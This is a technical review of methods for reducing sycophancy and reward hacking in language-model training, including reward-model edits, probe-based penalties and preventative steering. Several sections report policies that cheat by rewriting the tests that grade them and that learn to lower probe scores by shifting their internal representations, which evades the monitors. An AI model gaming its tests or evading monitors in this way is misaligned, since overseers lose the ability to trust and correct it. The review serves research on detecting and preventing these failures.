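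A related test shows that α needs tuning for each reward model, because a strength that helps one can discard useful information in another. Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, then measured the correlation between the label the reward model scored highest and whether the model ranked that question's answers correctly. In the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.18 before the edit to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. In Skywork-Llama, it was 0.35 both before the edit and at α = 0.5, but dropped to 0.13 at α = 1.

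The results for position were mixed. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama's stayed at about 7.7.

#### Effects on accuracy and answer selection

On RewardBench 2, mean accuracy was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, depending on which bias Fein and colleagues removed. Their statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points, but that margin is wide, about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points when they removed length bias. None of these figures covers the removal of agreement.

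They also ran best-of-N sampling with 64 answers per prompt, again only for length. On GSM8K, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy hardly changed for the other four models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, a length-adjusted comparison favoured the edited reward model's selections for four of the five models. For these prompts, they had to compute a new length direction from answers to similar instructions.

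In the same experiment, a rival method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, however, it was 0.12, slightly more than the 0.10 of the unedited models. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so a correction for length or agreement should be measured within prompts.

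### Where it failed

To test the effect of removing agreement, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They measured how often a false suggestion misled the reward model on questions where it ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, and how often a true suggestion helped on the rest. The table gives simple averages over their four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Misled by a false suggestion, before → after (%) | Helped by a true suggestion, before → after (%) |
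|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI, 8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |
| Average | 44.0 → 38.4 | 51.1 → 27.0 |

The projection reduced the benefit of true suggestions by 24 points and the harm from false ones by less than 6. None of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark improved on both rates. Sometimes the harm increased. On maths, for example, false suggestions misled AllenAI's model 75.6% of the time before the projection and 88.7% afterwards.

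Some of the drop in helpful influence, shown in the second column, is what indifference to agreement should produce. A reward model that ignored the user's suggestion would score close to zero in both columns, because a suggestion could hardly ever change its ranking. The drop still matters in practice, since the reward model could not answer these questions alone. But the failure in the first column is more serious. Most of the reward models' tendency to follow false suggestions survived, so it can't lie mainly along the single direction that Fein and colleagues removed.

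These rates do not fully show how editing the models affected warranted agreement. The clearest case would be a question that the reward model can answer itself and on which the user is also right. Fein and colleagues report how often the unedited models agreed with the user on such questions, but not how often the edited models did.

They attribute this to agreement lying along the same directions as useful signals. A separate test supports that explanation. They trained a linear classifier on the reward models' last activations to distinguish agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long answers from short ones. So that layer had no clear direction for unwanted agreement that they could have removed instead.

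Fixed subtraction has impaired language models too. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) reports an experiment on three models whose layers route each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Subtracting a constant direction removed 31–42% of the push towards the user's opinion, but the models kept only 65–75% of their original performance on GSM8K.

### Separate directions in language models

Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for unwanted and warranted agreement in the middle layers of a language model. They also tested whether these directions control behaviour separately. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, adding the direction for unwanted agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers. The larger of the side effects on warranted agreement and praise averaged 1.0 point. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points.

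In a test much closer to null-space projection, they also deleted all the directions they had found for one behaviour and checked whether a linear score could still detect the others. In later layers, deleting the directions for warranted agreement left unwanted agreement detectable, and vice versa. Deleting the directions for praise did not affect the detection of either.

The steering results are better evidence that unwanted agreement can be selectively increased than that it can be selectively reduced. In the controlled data, the models almost never endorsed a false claim before steering, so there was little to reduce. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried to reduce unwanted agreement on TruthfulQA questions, where Qwen endorsed the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the direction had a small, selective effect, lowering this rate to 45.3% and warranted agreement from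 6.2% to 6.0%.

#### Do the two results conflict?

The two groups examined different networks at different depths. In Qwen, an assistant model, the two agreement directions partly converged again from layer 30 onwards. Fein and colleagues studied the last layer of reward models, where the activation is used only to produce a single score. Information about the kind of agreement could be present in earlier layers and lost by the last one.

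The studies also used different questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments used simple sums and factual questions that the assistant reliably answered correctly. Fein and colleagues used broader benchmarks, and their rate of helpful influence covers only questions that the reward model got wrong. Without information about whether a claim is true, a network has no basis for representing the two kinds of agreement differently. Repeating the layer-by-layer analysis on a reward model, with questions it can answer correctly, would show which of these differences matters.

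The separate directions in language models may also have a simpler explanation than two kinds of agreement. Suppose a network has one direction a for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction c for giving a correct answer. Warranted agreement then lies along a + c and unwanted agreement along a − c, and the cosine between them is

(‖a‖² − ‖c‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖c‖²).

This is close to 1 if early layers barely represent correctness, and it is 0 once the two components have the same length. So one direction for agreement and one for correctness could produce the fall from 0.99 to 0.07 that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed.

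If this account is right, deleting the direction for unwanted agreement from a reward model would backfire. Suppose a and c have length 1, and the reward gives 2 points for being correct and 1 for agreeing. When the user is wrong, a correction scores 2 and an endorsement scores 1. Projecting out a − c changes both weights to 1.5, so both responses score 1.5. Null-space projection removes a direction's effect on the reward. That is the right goal for agreement in general, but endorsing a false claim should lower the reward, so a developer who finds a direction for unwanted agreement should penalise it rather than project it out.

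### Edited rewards in policy training

Fein and colleagues did not train any policies. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, did so with a similar edit. Their method changes the reward head by the same formula as the projection, but it replaces p with the direction

C = Cov(h, z),

where z is a learned score for an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy. Since w · C is the covariance of the reward with z, removing C completely would bring that covariance to zero on the data used to compute it. For a yes-or-no attribute, C is parallel to the difference between the two group means. What distinguishes it from Fein and colleagues' direction is therefore mostly the data. Liu and colleagues compute C from ordinary preference data, in which agreement can come with other qualities. The edit can then penalise agreement for the qualities that accompany it, as in the earlier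 example of removing a correlation from ArmoRM's ratings.

For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the edit strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. For each new dataset, the method then selects the attributes that most affect the reward. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks that test for bias. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model for best-of-N sampling and for GRPO training of small policies. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the resulting responses as less sycophantic and less needlessly long than those produced with the original reward model, and similar in quality. This is encouraging, but the method can combine edits for several attributes, so the drop in sycophancy may not come from the sycophancy edit. A developer would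 still need to check that the policy confirms true claims.

The projection could act on SAE features instead of a mean difference. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features that respond to formatting and suppresses them while the reward model scores an answer, but does not show that this works for agreement.

Even a successful edit can shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token. This is the same kind of penalty as the projection's, but with a rate set by hand. At the highest rate, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels without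 the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Praise could replace agreement in the same way. If the praise direction is as separate from the agreement direction in reward models as it is in language models, removing the agreement direction would leave any reward for flattery nearly intact.

The projection can also change the scale of the reward, and accuracy benchmarks do not measure this change. In one of the Skywork models, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.1 points. The idealised policy depends on exp(tR), so dividing all reward differences by four has the same effect as dividing t by four. A policy trained on the edited reward could therefore become less sycophantic than one trained on the original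 only because training changed it less. To rule this out, a developer can rescale the edited reward or compare the two policies at the same distance from the starting model.

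## Penalising an internal signal of agreement

With null-space projection, the developer chooses only a direction and a strength, and the reward head determines the penalty per unit of agreement. A probe gives the developer more freedom. The developer trains a separate classifier to score each answer for unwanted agreement and subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward. On the reward model's last layer, a linear probe can do no more than a projection along the same direction. But a probe can also use the policy's activations, or an earlier layer of the reward model, where the two kinds of agreement may be easier to tell apart.

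### From a probe to a penalty

The developer first trains the probe on answers labelled as sycophantic or not. Its output S is higher for answers that look more sycophantic. The new reward, which Papadatos and Freedman call a surrogate reward, is

R̂(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ S(x, y).

Finally, the developer optimises the policy against R̂ instead of R, either by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning.

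The covariance rule helps with the choice of λ. Under the new reward, the average of any attribute g initially changes at the rate Cov(g, R) − λ Cov(g, S). If S measures agreement perfectly, agreement stops growing at

λ = Cov(S, R) / Var(S) = ρ σ_R / σ_S,

where ρ is the correlation between the probe's score and the reward, and σ_R and σ_S are their standard deviations among answers to the same prompt.

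In the four-answer example, λ is again 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Helpfulness initially grows at a rate of 0.25 without the penalty and 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.16 with it, which is about a third slower.

That average combines questions with very different results. Suppose again that the four rows pool many factual questions and the user's claim is true in 80% of them. The penalty discourages correct answers where the user is right and encourages them where the user is wrong, as a negative w does in the toy reward.

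| What the probe responds to | Growth of correct answers, user right | Growth of correct answers, user wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All agreement, λ = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Only endorsements of false claims, λ = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If the probe detects all agreement, a λ above 1 would train the policy to contradict true claims. A probe for unwanted agreement removes this limit on λ and improves the average, so careful labelling matters more than a careful choice of λ.

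A λ of 0.6 also holds agreement steady only at the start. As with the correction to ArmoRM's ratings, helpful answers get a higher reward if they do not agree, so stronger optimisation favours helpful answers that do not agree. Agreement falls from 50% to 49% at t = 1 and 45% at t = 2, and eventually approaches zero. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, keeping it at 50% would require a λ of 0.57 at t = 1 and 0.49 at t = 2. A developer who sets λ once, before training, will tend to penalise agreement too much later in training.

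### The first test on sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman ran the first direct test of this method on sycophancy. They trained their probe on 398 examples from four sources. In the first, a user states an opinion about research on language processing, and any answer that agrees counts as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these examples gave every kind of agreement a positive score, including agreement with plain facts. The second source corrects for this by having a user claim that a film review is positive or negative, and counting the answer as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant are both wrong. The other two sources are open-ended questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and comments on poems that the user likes or dislikes.

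The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave sycophantic answers higher scores on political questions outside its training data. But only the film reviews, about a quarter of the examples, train it to distinguish warranted from unwanted agreement.

To set λ, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems. They measured how much the reward and the probe's score varied among comments on the same poem, and chose λ so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the reward, which gives λ = 0.75 σ_R / σ_S. When ρ is below 0.75, this is more than is needed to stop agreement from growing. In the four-answer example, ρ is 0.6 and the rule gives a λ of 0.75, so agreement starts to fall at once. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but it therefore penalises agreement as heavily when the reward already falls with agreement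 as when it rises with it.

The test used 300 poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote comments on each poem for a user who liked it, a user who disliked it and a user who gave no opinion. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, then chose the best of up to 32 comments, with or without the penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the comment was more positive when the user stated an opinion than when the user gave none. The sycophancy score is this frequency for users who liked the poem minus the frequency for users who disliked it.

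As N increased, the gap widened with the original reward but narrowed with the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman plot these changes but do not quantify them. In a smaller test with another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even with the original reward, and the penalty narrowed it further.

The result shows that a probe's score can counteract a reward model's preference for flattering comments. It provides little evidence about warranted agreement, because there is no correct verdict on a poem. The labels may also have made the task easier, because in the poem examples used for training, the sycophantic comments were positive or negative to match the user, while the others were more neutral. A probe that only detected strong opinions would fit those labels, and penalising its score would also narrow the gap. Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether the selected comments were still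 useful.

They also did not train a policy, so none could adapt to the probe. At most, a large N can pick out answers that the probe happens to score wrongly.

### Applying the penalty during reinforcement learning

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used an internal signal to penalise cheating, rather than sycophancy, during reinforcement learning. They tested this on coding problems in which the model could rewrite the tests that graded its solution. Their method, Advantage Modification, uses a concept direction for taking shortcuts. They computed the direction from 60 pairs of sentences, none about code, that contrast gaming a measure with serving its purpose. In one pair, for example, the first sentence describes a plan to close support tickets without fixing the problem, and the second describes a plan to fix it.

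Each answer's score sᵢ is the dot product of its activation with this direction. Wu and Tang compare the score with the mean s̄ and standard deviation σ_s of the scores for the same prompt:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / max(σ_s, 0.1).

They then reduce the reward rᵢ in one of two ways, but only if zᵢ is positive:

- additive: r′ᵢ = rᵢ − α zᵢ
- multiplicative: r′ᵢ = rᵢ (1 − α σ(zᵢ)), where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

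Here α plays the role of λ, and Wu and Tang set it to 2. Their penalty is one-sided, so an answer already below the average gains nothing by scoring lower. Papadatos and Freedman's penalty is linear, so an answer with a strongly negative probe score earns a bonus, which could encourage a policy to make a show of independence.

#### Penalty before normalisation

Wu and Tang apply the penalty before computing the advantages, so the group's mean and standard deviation are calculated from the penalised rewards. The order matters because this version of GRPO also divides each advantage by that standard deviation.

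This order has a side effect when rewards tie. Suppose all the answers to an easy question are correct and earn the same reward. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the policy. With even a tiny penalty, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their small standard deviation scales these differences up to advantages of ordinary size. The probe alone then determines the direction of the update, and making λ smaller hardly helps. If the probe measures agreement, training would steadily discourage the policy from confirming a user's true claims on the questions the policy answers best. To avoid this amplification, a developer could leave out the division or skip groups whose original rewards are equal.

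#### Results

The table shows the share of test problems on which the trained model cheated when cheating was possible, and the share it solved when cheating was impossible. The text judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each answer and triggered a penalty if the answer appeared to exploit the grading.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated (%) | Phi-4-mini: solved (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: solved (%) |
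|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Text judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative penalty did best, but it beat a judge that needs no access to activations by only 7 to 9 points. It had a similar effect on two Qwen3 models, reducing cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in one and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other.

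The two forms may differ so much because, at α = 2, only the multiplicative penalty makes cheating score lower than an honest failure. Successful cheating earned 3.5 points, while honest code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. For a cheating answer with z = 1, the additive penalty leaves 1.5 points, while the multiplicative penalty leaves 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73) ≈ −1.6. With α = 1, the multiplicative penalty would leave 0.9 points, which is still more than an honest failure earned, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time in that setting. A penalty therefore has to make the unwanted behaviour score lower than the policy's realistic alternative, which on hard problems is often an honest failure.

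Wu and Tang describe the multiplicative form as a discount, but at α = 2 it makes every positive reward negative when z is positive. This affects correct, honest answers too, since some answers in every group score above the group's average. The damage they report is small. When Phi-4-mini had no access to the tests, it solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. Agreement could be a harder case, because confirming a true claim probably raises an agreement score more than honest code raises a shortcut score. An absolute threshold would avoid penalising answers in groups where none are sycophantic.

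Wu and Tang write that the score comes from the activation at the prompt's last token, but this cannot be right. A transformer that writes from left to right computes this activation before it produces any of the answer, so all answers to a prompt share it. Every zᵢ would then be zero and there would be no penalty. Since the penalty clearly changed the results, and the paper plots scores that differ between answers, Wu and Tang presumably used activations from the answers themselves. They do not specify which tokens, so anyone who copies the method has to choose.

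They also recomputed the shortcut direction in trained models to check whether reinforcement learning had changed it, and found a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original. But they had trained those models without the penalty, so nothing in the training favoured a change. The check does not show how much the direction would change if a policy could increase its reward by scoring lower along it.

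### Changing the behaviour or only the score

Any penalty on a probe's score gives the policy two ways to improve its reward. It can stop agreeing with false claims, or it can keep agreeing in a way that the probe scores lower. The score may fall because the policy writes the kinds of answers that the probe already misjudged before training. Or, if the probe uses the activations of the network being trained, the score may fall because the network comes to represent the same answer differently. This change in score for the same text is the E[ω Δs] term in Soubki and colleagues' equation.

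#### Probes on a frozen copy

The developer can close the second route by running the policy's answers through a frozen copy of the model and applying the probe there. A probe on a reward model also closes this route, provided the reward model stays fixed. Each answer then needs an extra pass through a second network.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used this arrangement against hallucinations, which are invented facts. The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes located factual claims in a long answer and estimated whether each was invented. When they flagged a claim, the policy had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes on the frozen copy scored the retractions and corrections, and this score was part of the reward. These probes therefore rewarded a wanted behaviour instead of penalising an unwanted one. The reward also depended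 on whether the text was legible and on topic, which made it harder for the policy to raise the probes' scores with unnatural text.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. This made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The remaining 10 came from changes in the policy's unassisted writing. The policy made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer, and its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

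Prasad and colleagues then moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained policy, where the probes worked equally well. This is good evidence that training had not disturbed the relevant representations, though the policy had no incentive to disturb them while the probes read the frozen copy. The evidence against the first route is less direct. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so an error it made in both would look like progress, although the researchers also checked labels by hand. They conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier than fooling the probe, but acknowledge that further optimisation could reverse this. They mention sycophancy only as a future application.

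Cost is a strong argument for probes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

#### Probes under training pressure

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, offers encouraging early evidence from coding. They trained Qwen3-4B on problems with a loophole like Wu and Tang's. The trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems without any countermeasure, and on none with a penalty based on a probe. The probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training, yet it did better than an artificial detector with 90% accuracy, with which the models still cheated 15% of the time on average.

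Each of these figures comes from three runs of 200 steps. In the benchmark runs where cheating became established, accuracy across all types of detector fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. There were too few such runs to tell whether the policies had learned to evade the detectors.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), by the same researchers, reports a further experiment with ten runs per condition and 400 steps. Most runs with a simple probe penalty ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training. A difference between the probes helps reconcile this result with the earlier one. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this form of cheating, while the later probe was trained on general examples of deception, which is closer to a developer's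 position when nobody has yet seen the behaviour that training will produce.

This time the probe used the activations of the policy in training, and Wong and colleagues could separate the two routes by giving the same answers to the trained policy and the original model and comparing the probe's scores. At first the policy exploited the probe's existing errors. After cheating had become common, its representations changed as well, and the same answers scored 0.24 lower on average with the trained policy than with the original model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened although the policy received the penalty only as part of an ordinary scalar reward, with no gradient passing through the probe.

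They also trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, none ended in cheating and the probe's scores did not shift. On seven new runs the probe again suppressed cheating, but its scores for the same text fell by 0.32. A low rate of bad behaviour therefore does not prove that the probe is still accurate.

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real detectors that were at least as accurate. The artificial detectors made random errors, which gave the policy no pattern to learn, whereas a probe's errors are systematic. A developer learns more by labelling a sample of the policy's answers during training and checking the probe against it than by relying on the probe's score on a fixed test set.

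#### How large the penalty should be

These experiments also show why λ cannot simply be very large. Consider a fixed penalty λ for every answer that the probe flags. The unwanted behaviour stops paying when

λ × (share of bad answers flagged − share of good answers flagged) > the extra reward for the bad behaviour.

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, for example, cheating earned 3.5 points, while an honest attempt earned about 1.55 on average at the stage when cheating usually broke out. If a detector flagged 90% of cheating answers and 10% of honest ones, a 3-point penalty for each flagged answer would reduce the average reward for cheating by 2.7 points, to 0.8, and the average for honest attempts by 0.3, to about 1.25.

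With a weak probe, the two shares are close together and λ has to be large, but then the probe starts to dominate the reward. Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher relative penalty cheated less (correlation −0.65), but the probe's scores for the same text also fell more (correlation −0.24 with the change in score). In the most extreme setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the policy ended up lowering its probe score instead of solving problems.

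An alternative to penalising flagged answers is to screen them, which means dropping them from the update. A penalty teaches the policy how flagged answers differ from unflagged ones, because the flagged ones get less reward. Screening removes that comparison. In the coding experiments, screening eliminated the shift in probe scores, though some runs still cheated with answers that the probe had missed from the start.

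#### A reinforcement learning test on sycophancy

Wong and colleagues also ran the experiment that Papadatos and Freedman left out. Qwen3-4B answered patients' questions from a medical website. Half of the questions included a correct suggestion from the patient, and the other half included a false one, such as that smoking strengthens the gums. An answer earned 1 point if it matched a physician's reply, 0.5 if it didn't match but agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise. Correct answers always earned the most, but the policy still learned to endorse more false suggestions. It also began to use phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often, although the scoring did not directly reward them. This looks like the hitchhiking that the covariance rule predicts.

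The probe was trained to detect sycophancy using answers that a model wrote when instructed to be sycophantic. It transferred poorly to the medical questions, with an AUC of 0.65. A simple penalty based on the probe did not reduce sycophancy.

The inequality above suggests a reason. At a strict threshold, the probe flagged 18% of the sycophantic answers and 10% of the others. A policy that cannot find the right answer gains 0.5 points by agreeing with the patient. Because the two shares differ by only 8 percentage points, cancelling that gain would require a penalty of over 6 points, in a task where the highest reward is 1.

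The researchers then lowered the threshold, screened answers instead of penalising them, and replaced hard training questions with easier ones. Together, these changes cut the sycophancy rate by 22.4 points compared with training without any countermeasure, bringing it down to the level of a model trained without the partial credit for agreeing. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell by 1.2 points. A text judge did about as well, cutting the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy, when the researchers combined it with the easier questions, a lower threshold and a stronger judging model.

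This is the best evidence so far that an internal signal can reduce sycophancy in reinforcement learning, but the probe accounts for only part of the reduction. At the lower threshold, it flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers and 48% of the others, so screening with it only halves the odds that a remaining answer is sycophantic. The easier questions also helped, since a policy that can find the right answer gains less from giving one that earns partial credit. Removing any one of the three changes made the result worse.

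A better probe, trained on medical answers from earlier runs in which the model had become sycophantic, reached an AUC of 0.91, but Wong and colleagues did not use it in training. They also did not test a probe on a frozen copy, so nobody knows which of these two improvements would help more with agreement.

The probe transferred badly in the third task, writing short biographies. The reward gave too much weight to detail, and the policy learned to invent facts. The probe, trained on other examples of hallucination, detected 68% of the bad answers in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the policy's training. Even the improved design lowered the rate of biographies with invented facts by just 9 points, compared with 86 for a text judge.

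The trained policy should still confirm correct suggestions, but the medical results don't show whether it did. Half of the patients' suggestions were correct, so the experiment could have tested this. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions without a suggestion. A policy that had learned to reject every suggestion would have scored just as well on reduced sycophancy, and might not have lost any accuracy on questions without one.

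## Steering activations and filtering gradients during training

Projections and penalties change the reward. A developer can also leave the reward or the training data unchanged and alter activations, prompts or gradients during training to change what the policy learns. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers, and may not apply to training with a scalar reward.

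### Steering during use or during training

The simplest way to suppress a trait is to subtract its direction from the residual stream whenever the model answers. This needs no training, but it disturbs every answer. Preventative steering instead adds the direction during training and stops adding it afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), their term for the directions of traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and malice.

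*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compares the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data. Training raised the model's accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Both approaches brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector during use reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and hardly affected the MMLU score.

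### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow the original recipe and examine why it works. A language model answers questions that invite a trait, once under an instruction to show the trait and once under an instruction to avoid it. A judge model filters out answers that do not follow the instruction. The vector v is the difference between the two sets' mean activations in the model that the researchers want to train. During fine-tuning, they replace the activation h at one layer with

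h̃ = h + εv

at every token, where ε sets the strength. The optimiser updates the weights as usual. After training, they remove εv.

A one-parameter model shows why this can work. Suppose the model agrees with users with probability σ(θ + ε), where θ is what the weights have learned, ε is the shift from steering, and σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. If 90% of the training answers agree, supervised training changes θ in proportion to 0.9 − σ(θ + ε), so θ stops changing when the steered model agrees 90% of the time. The table starts from θ = 0, where the unsteered model agrees half the time.

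| Steering ε | Agreement with steering, before training | Initial push on θ | Agreement after training, steering removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | +0.78 | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | +0.40 | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | +0.02 | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | −0.08 | 14% |

At ε = 2, the vector supplies nearly all the agreement in the data, so the weights have little left to learn. At ε = 4, it supplies too much, and training compensates by making the weights less agreeable than they were at the start. When the vector steers away from agreement, the weights must learn extra agreement to compensate.

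#### Measuring and changing the gradient

Grant and colleagues looked for this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on openly malicious answers. They measured the cosine between v and the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. A positive value means training pushes towards the trait. Before training, the average cosine was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with steering at ε = 2. Both values are small, but steering with a random vector of the same length did not reverse the push along v.

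They then changed the gradient's component along v at every layer and token, without adding any vector. The table shows a judge's score for malice, from 0 to 100, after one pass through the data.

| Change to the component along v | Malicious training data | Ordinary training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Force it to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Force it to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |
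| Remove it | 89.6 | 0.0 |

The direction of the push matters, since the same changes along a random direction had no effect. But removing the push hardly slowed learning. Preventative steering therefore seems to work partly by pushing against the trait, rather than only cancelling the push towards it. This explains only part of the effect, because when Grant and colleagues removed the component from a run with preventative steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90. The forced changes are only a diagnostic tool, because continuing them beyond one pass made the model incoherent.

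Protection kept improving as the steering strength increased, with malice scores of 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A common explanation is that the vector "explains away" the trait, so that the training data become less surprising and leave less to learn. The measurements fit this only at low strengths, because the loss on the malicious answers was lowest at ε = 0.75 and by ε = 2 was higher than without steering (3.97 against 3.70).

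The single-parameter model accounts for this combination. Once the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, the loss rises and the push on the weights reverses. Grant and colleagues derive the same link for a real network:

dL/dε = Σₜ ∇ₕₜL · v.

The sum runs over the steered tokens. The loss L therefore reaches its minimum where the total push along v changes sign, and the two points nearly coincided in the measurements. The single-parameter model also predicts that the trait should stop growing beyond that point, but the malice score at ε = 1 was 63.3, far above the starting value of zero. The real network evidently learned much of the trait by means other than v.

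### Results on sycophancy

Sycophantic training data raised the same model's sycophancy score to 94.1. Steering with the matching vector at ε = 1.5 reduced it to 56.2. Sycophancy also fits the gradient account less well than the other traits. Before training, the push along the sycophancy vector was slightly negative (−0.0013), yet the model became highly sycophantic without steering.

Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training a malicious model on malicious data, its maliciousness score was 61 points lower with steering than without it. This would be useful against sycophancy, because Yang and colleagues found that most of it was present before preference training. Chen and Arditi report that steering during training on ordinary medical answers reduced the sycophancy score from its baseline to about zero. But a judge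 assigns this score by rating open-ended answers for sycophancy, so it does not measure how often the model still confirmed true claims.

A maths experiment comes closer to separating the two kinds of agreement. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, trained Gemma 2B on problems in which the user proposes the correct answer and the model confirms it and works through the solution. All the agreement in the data is warranted, but the model also learns to endorse wrong proposals. Preventative steering with a vector from prompts close to the task almost eliminated this without lowering accuracy on questions that had no proposed answer. A vector from more general prompts was less effective. Neither measure shows whether the steered model still confirmed correct proposals.

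The main drawback of preventative steering is that it can also weaken traits the model is meant to learn, which tests of general knowledge don't measure. Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit they wanted it to keep. Steering at ε = 2 lowered the malice score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also lowered the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. If the training answers are both agreeable and helpful, preventative steering could likewise weaken what the model learns about being helpful, even if its MMLU score doesn't change.

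### Requesting the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to the input. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "Agree with whatever the user believes", to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced it in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

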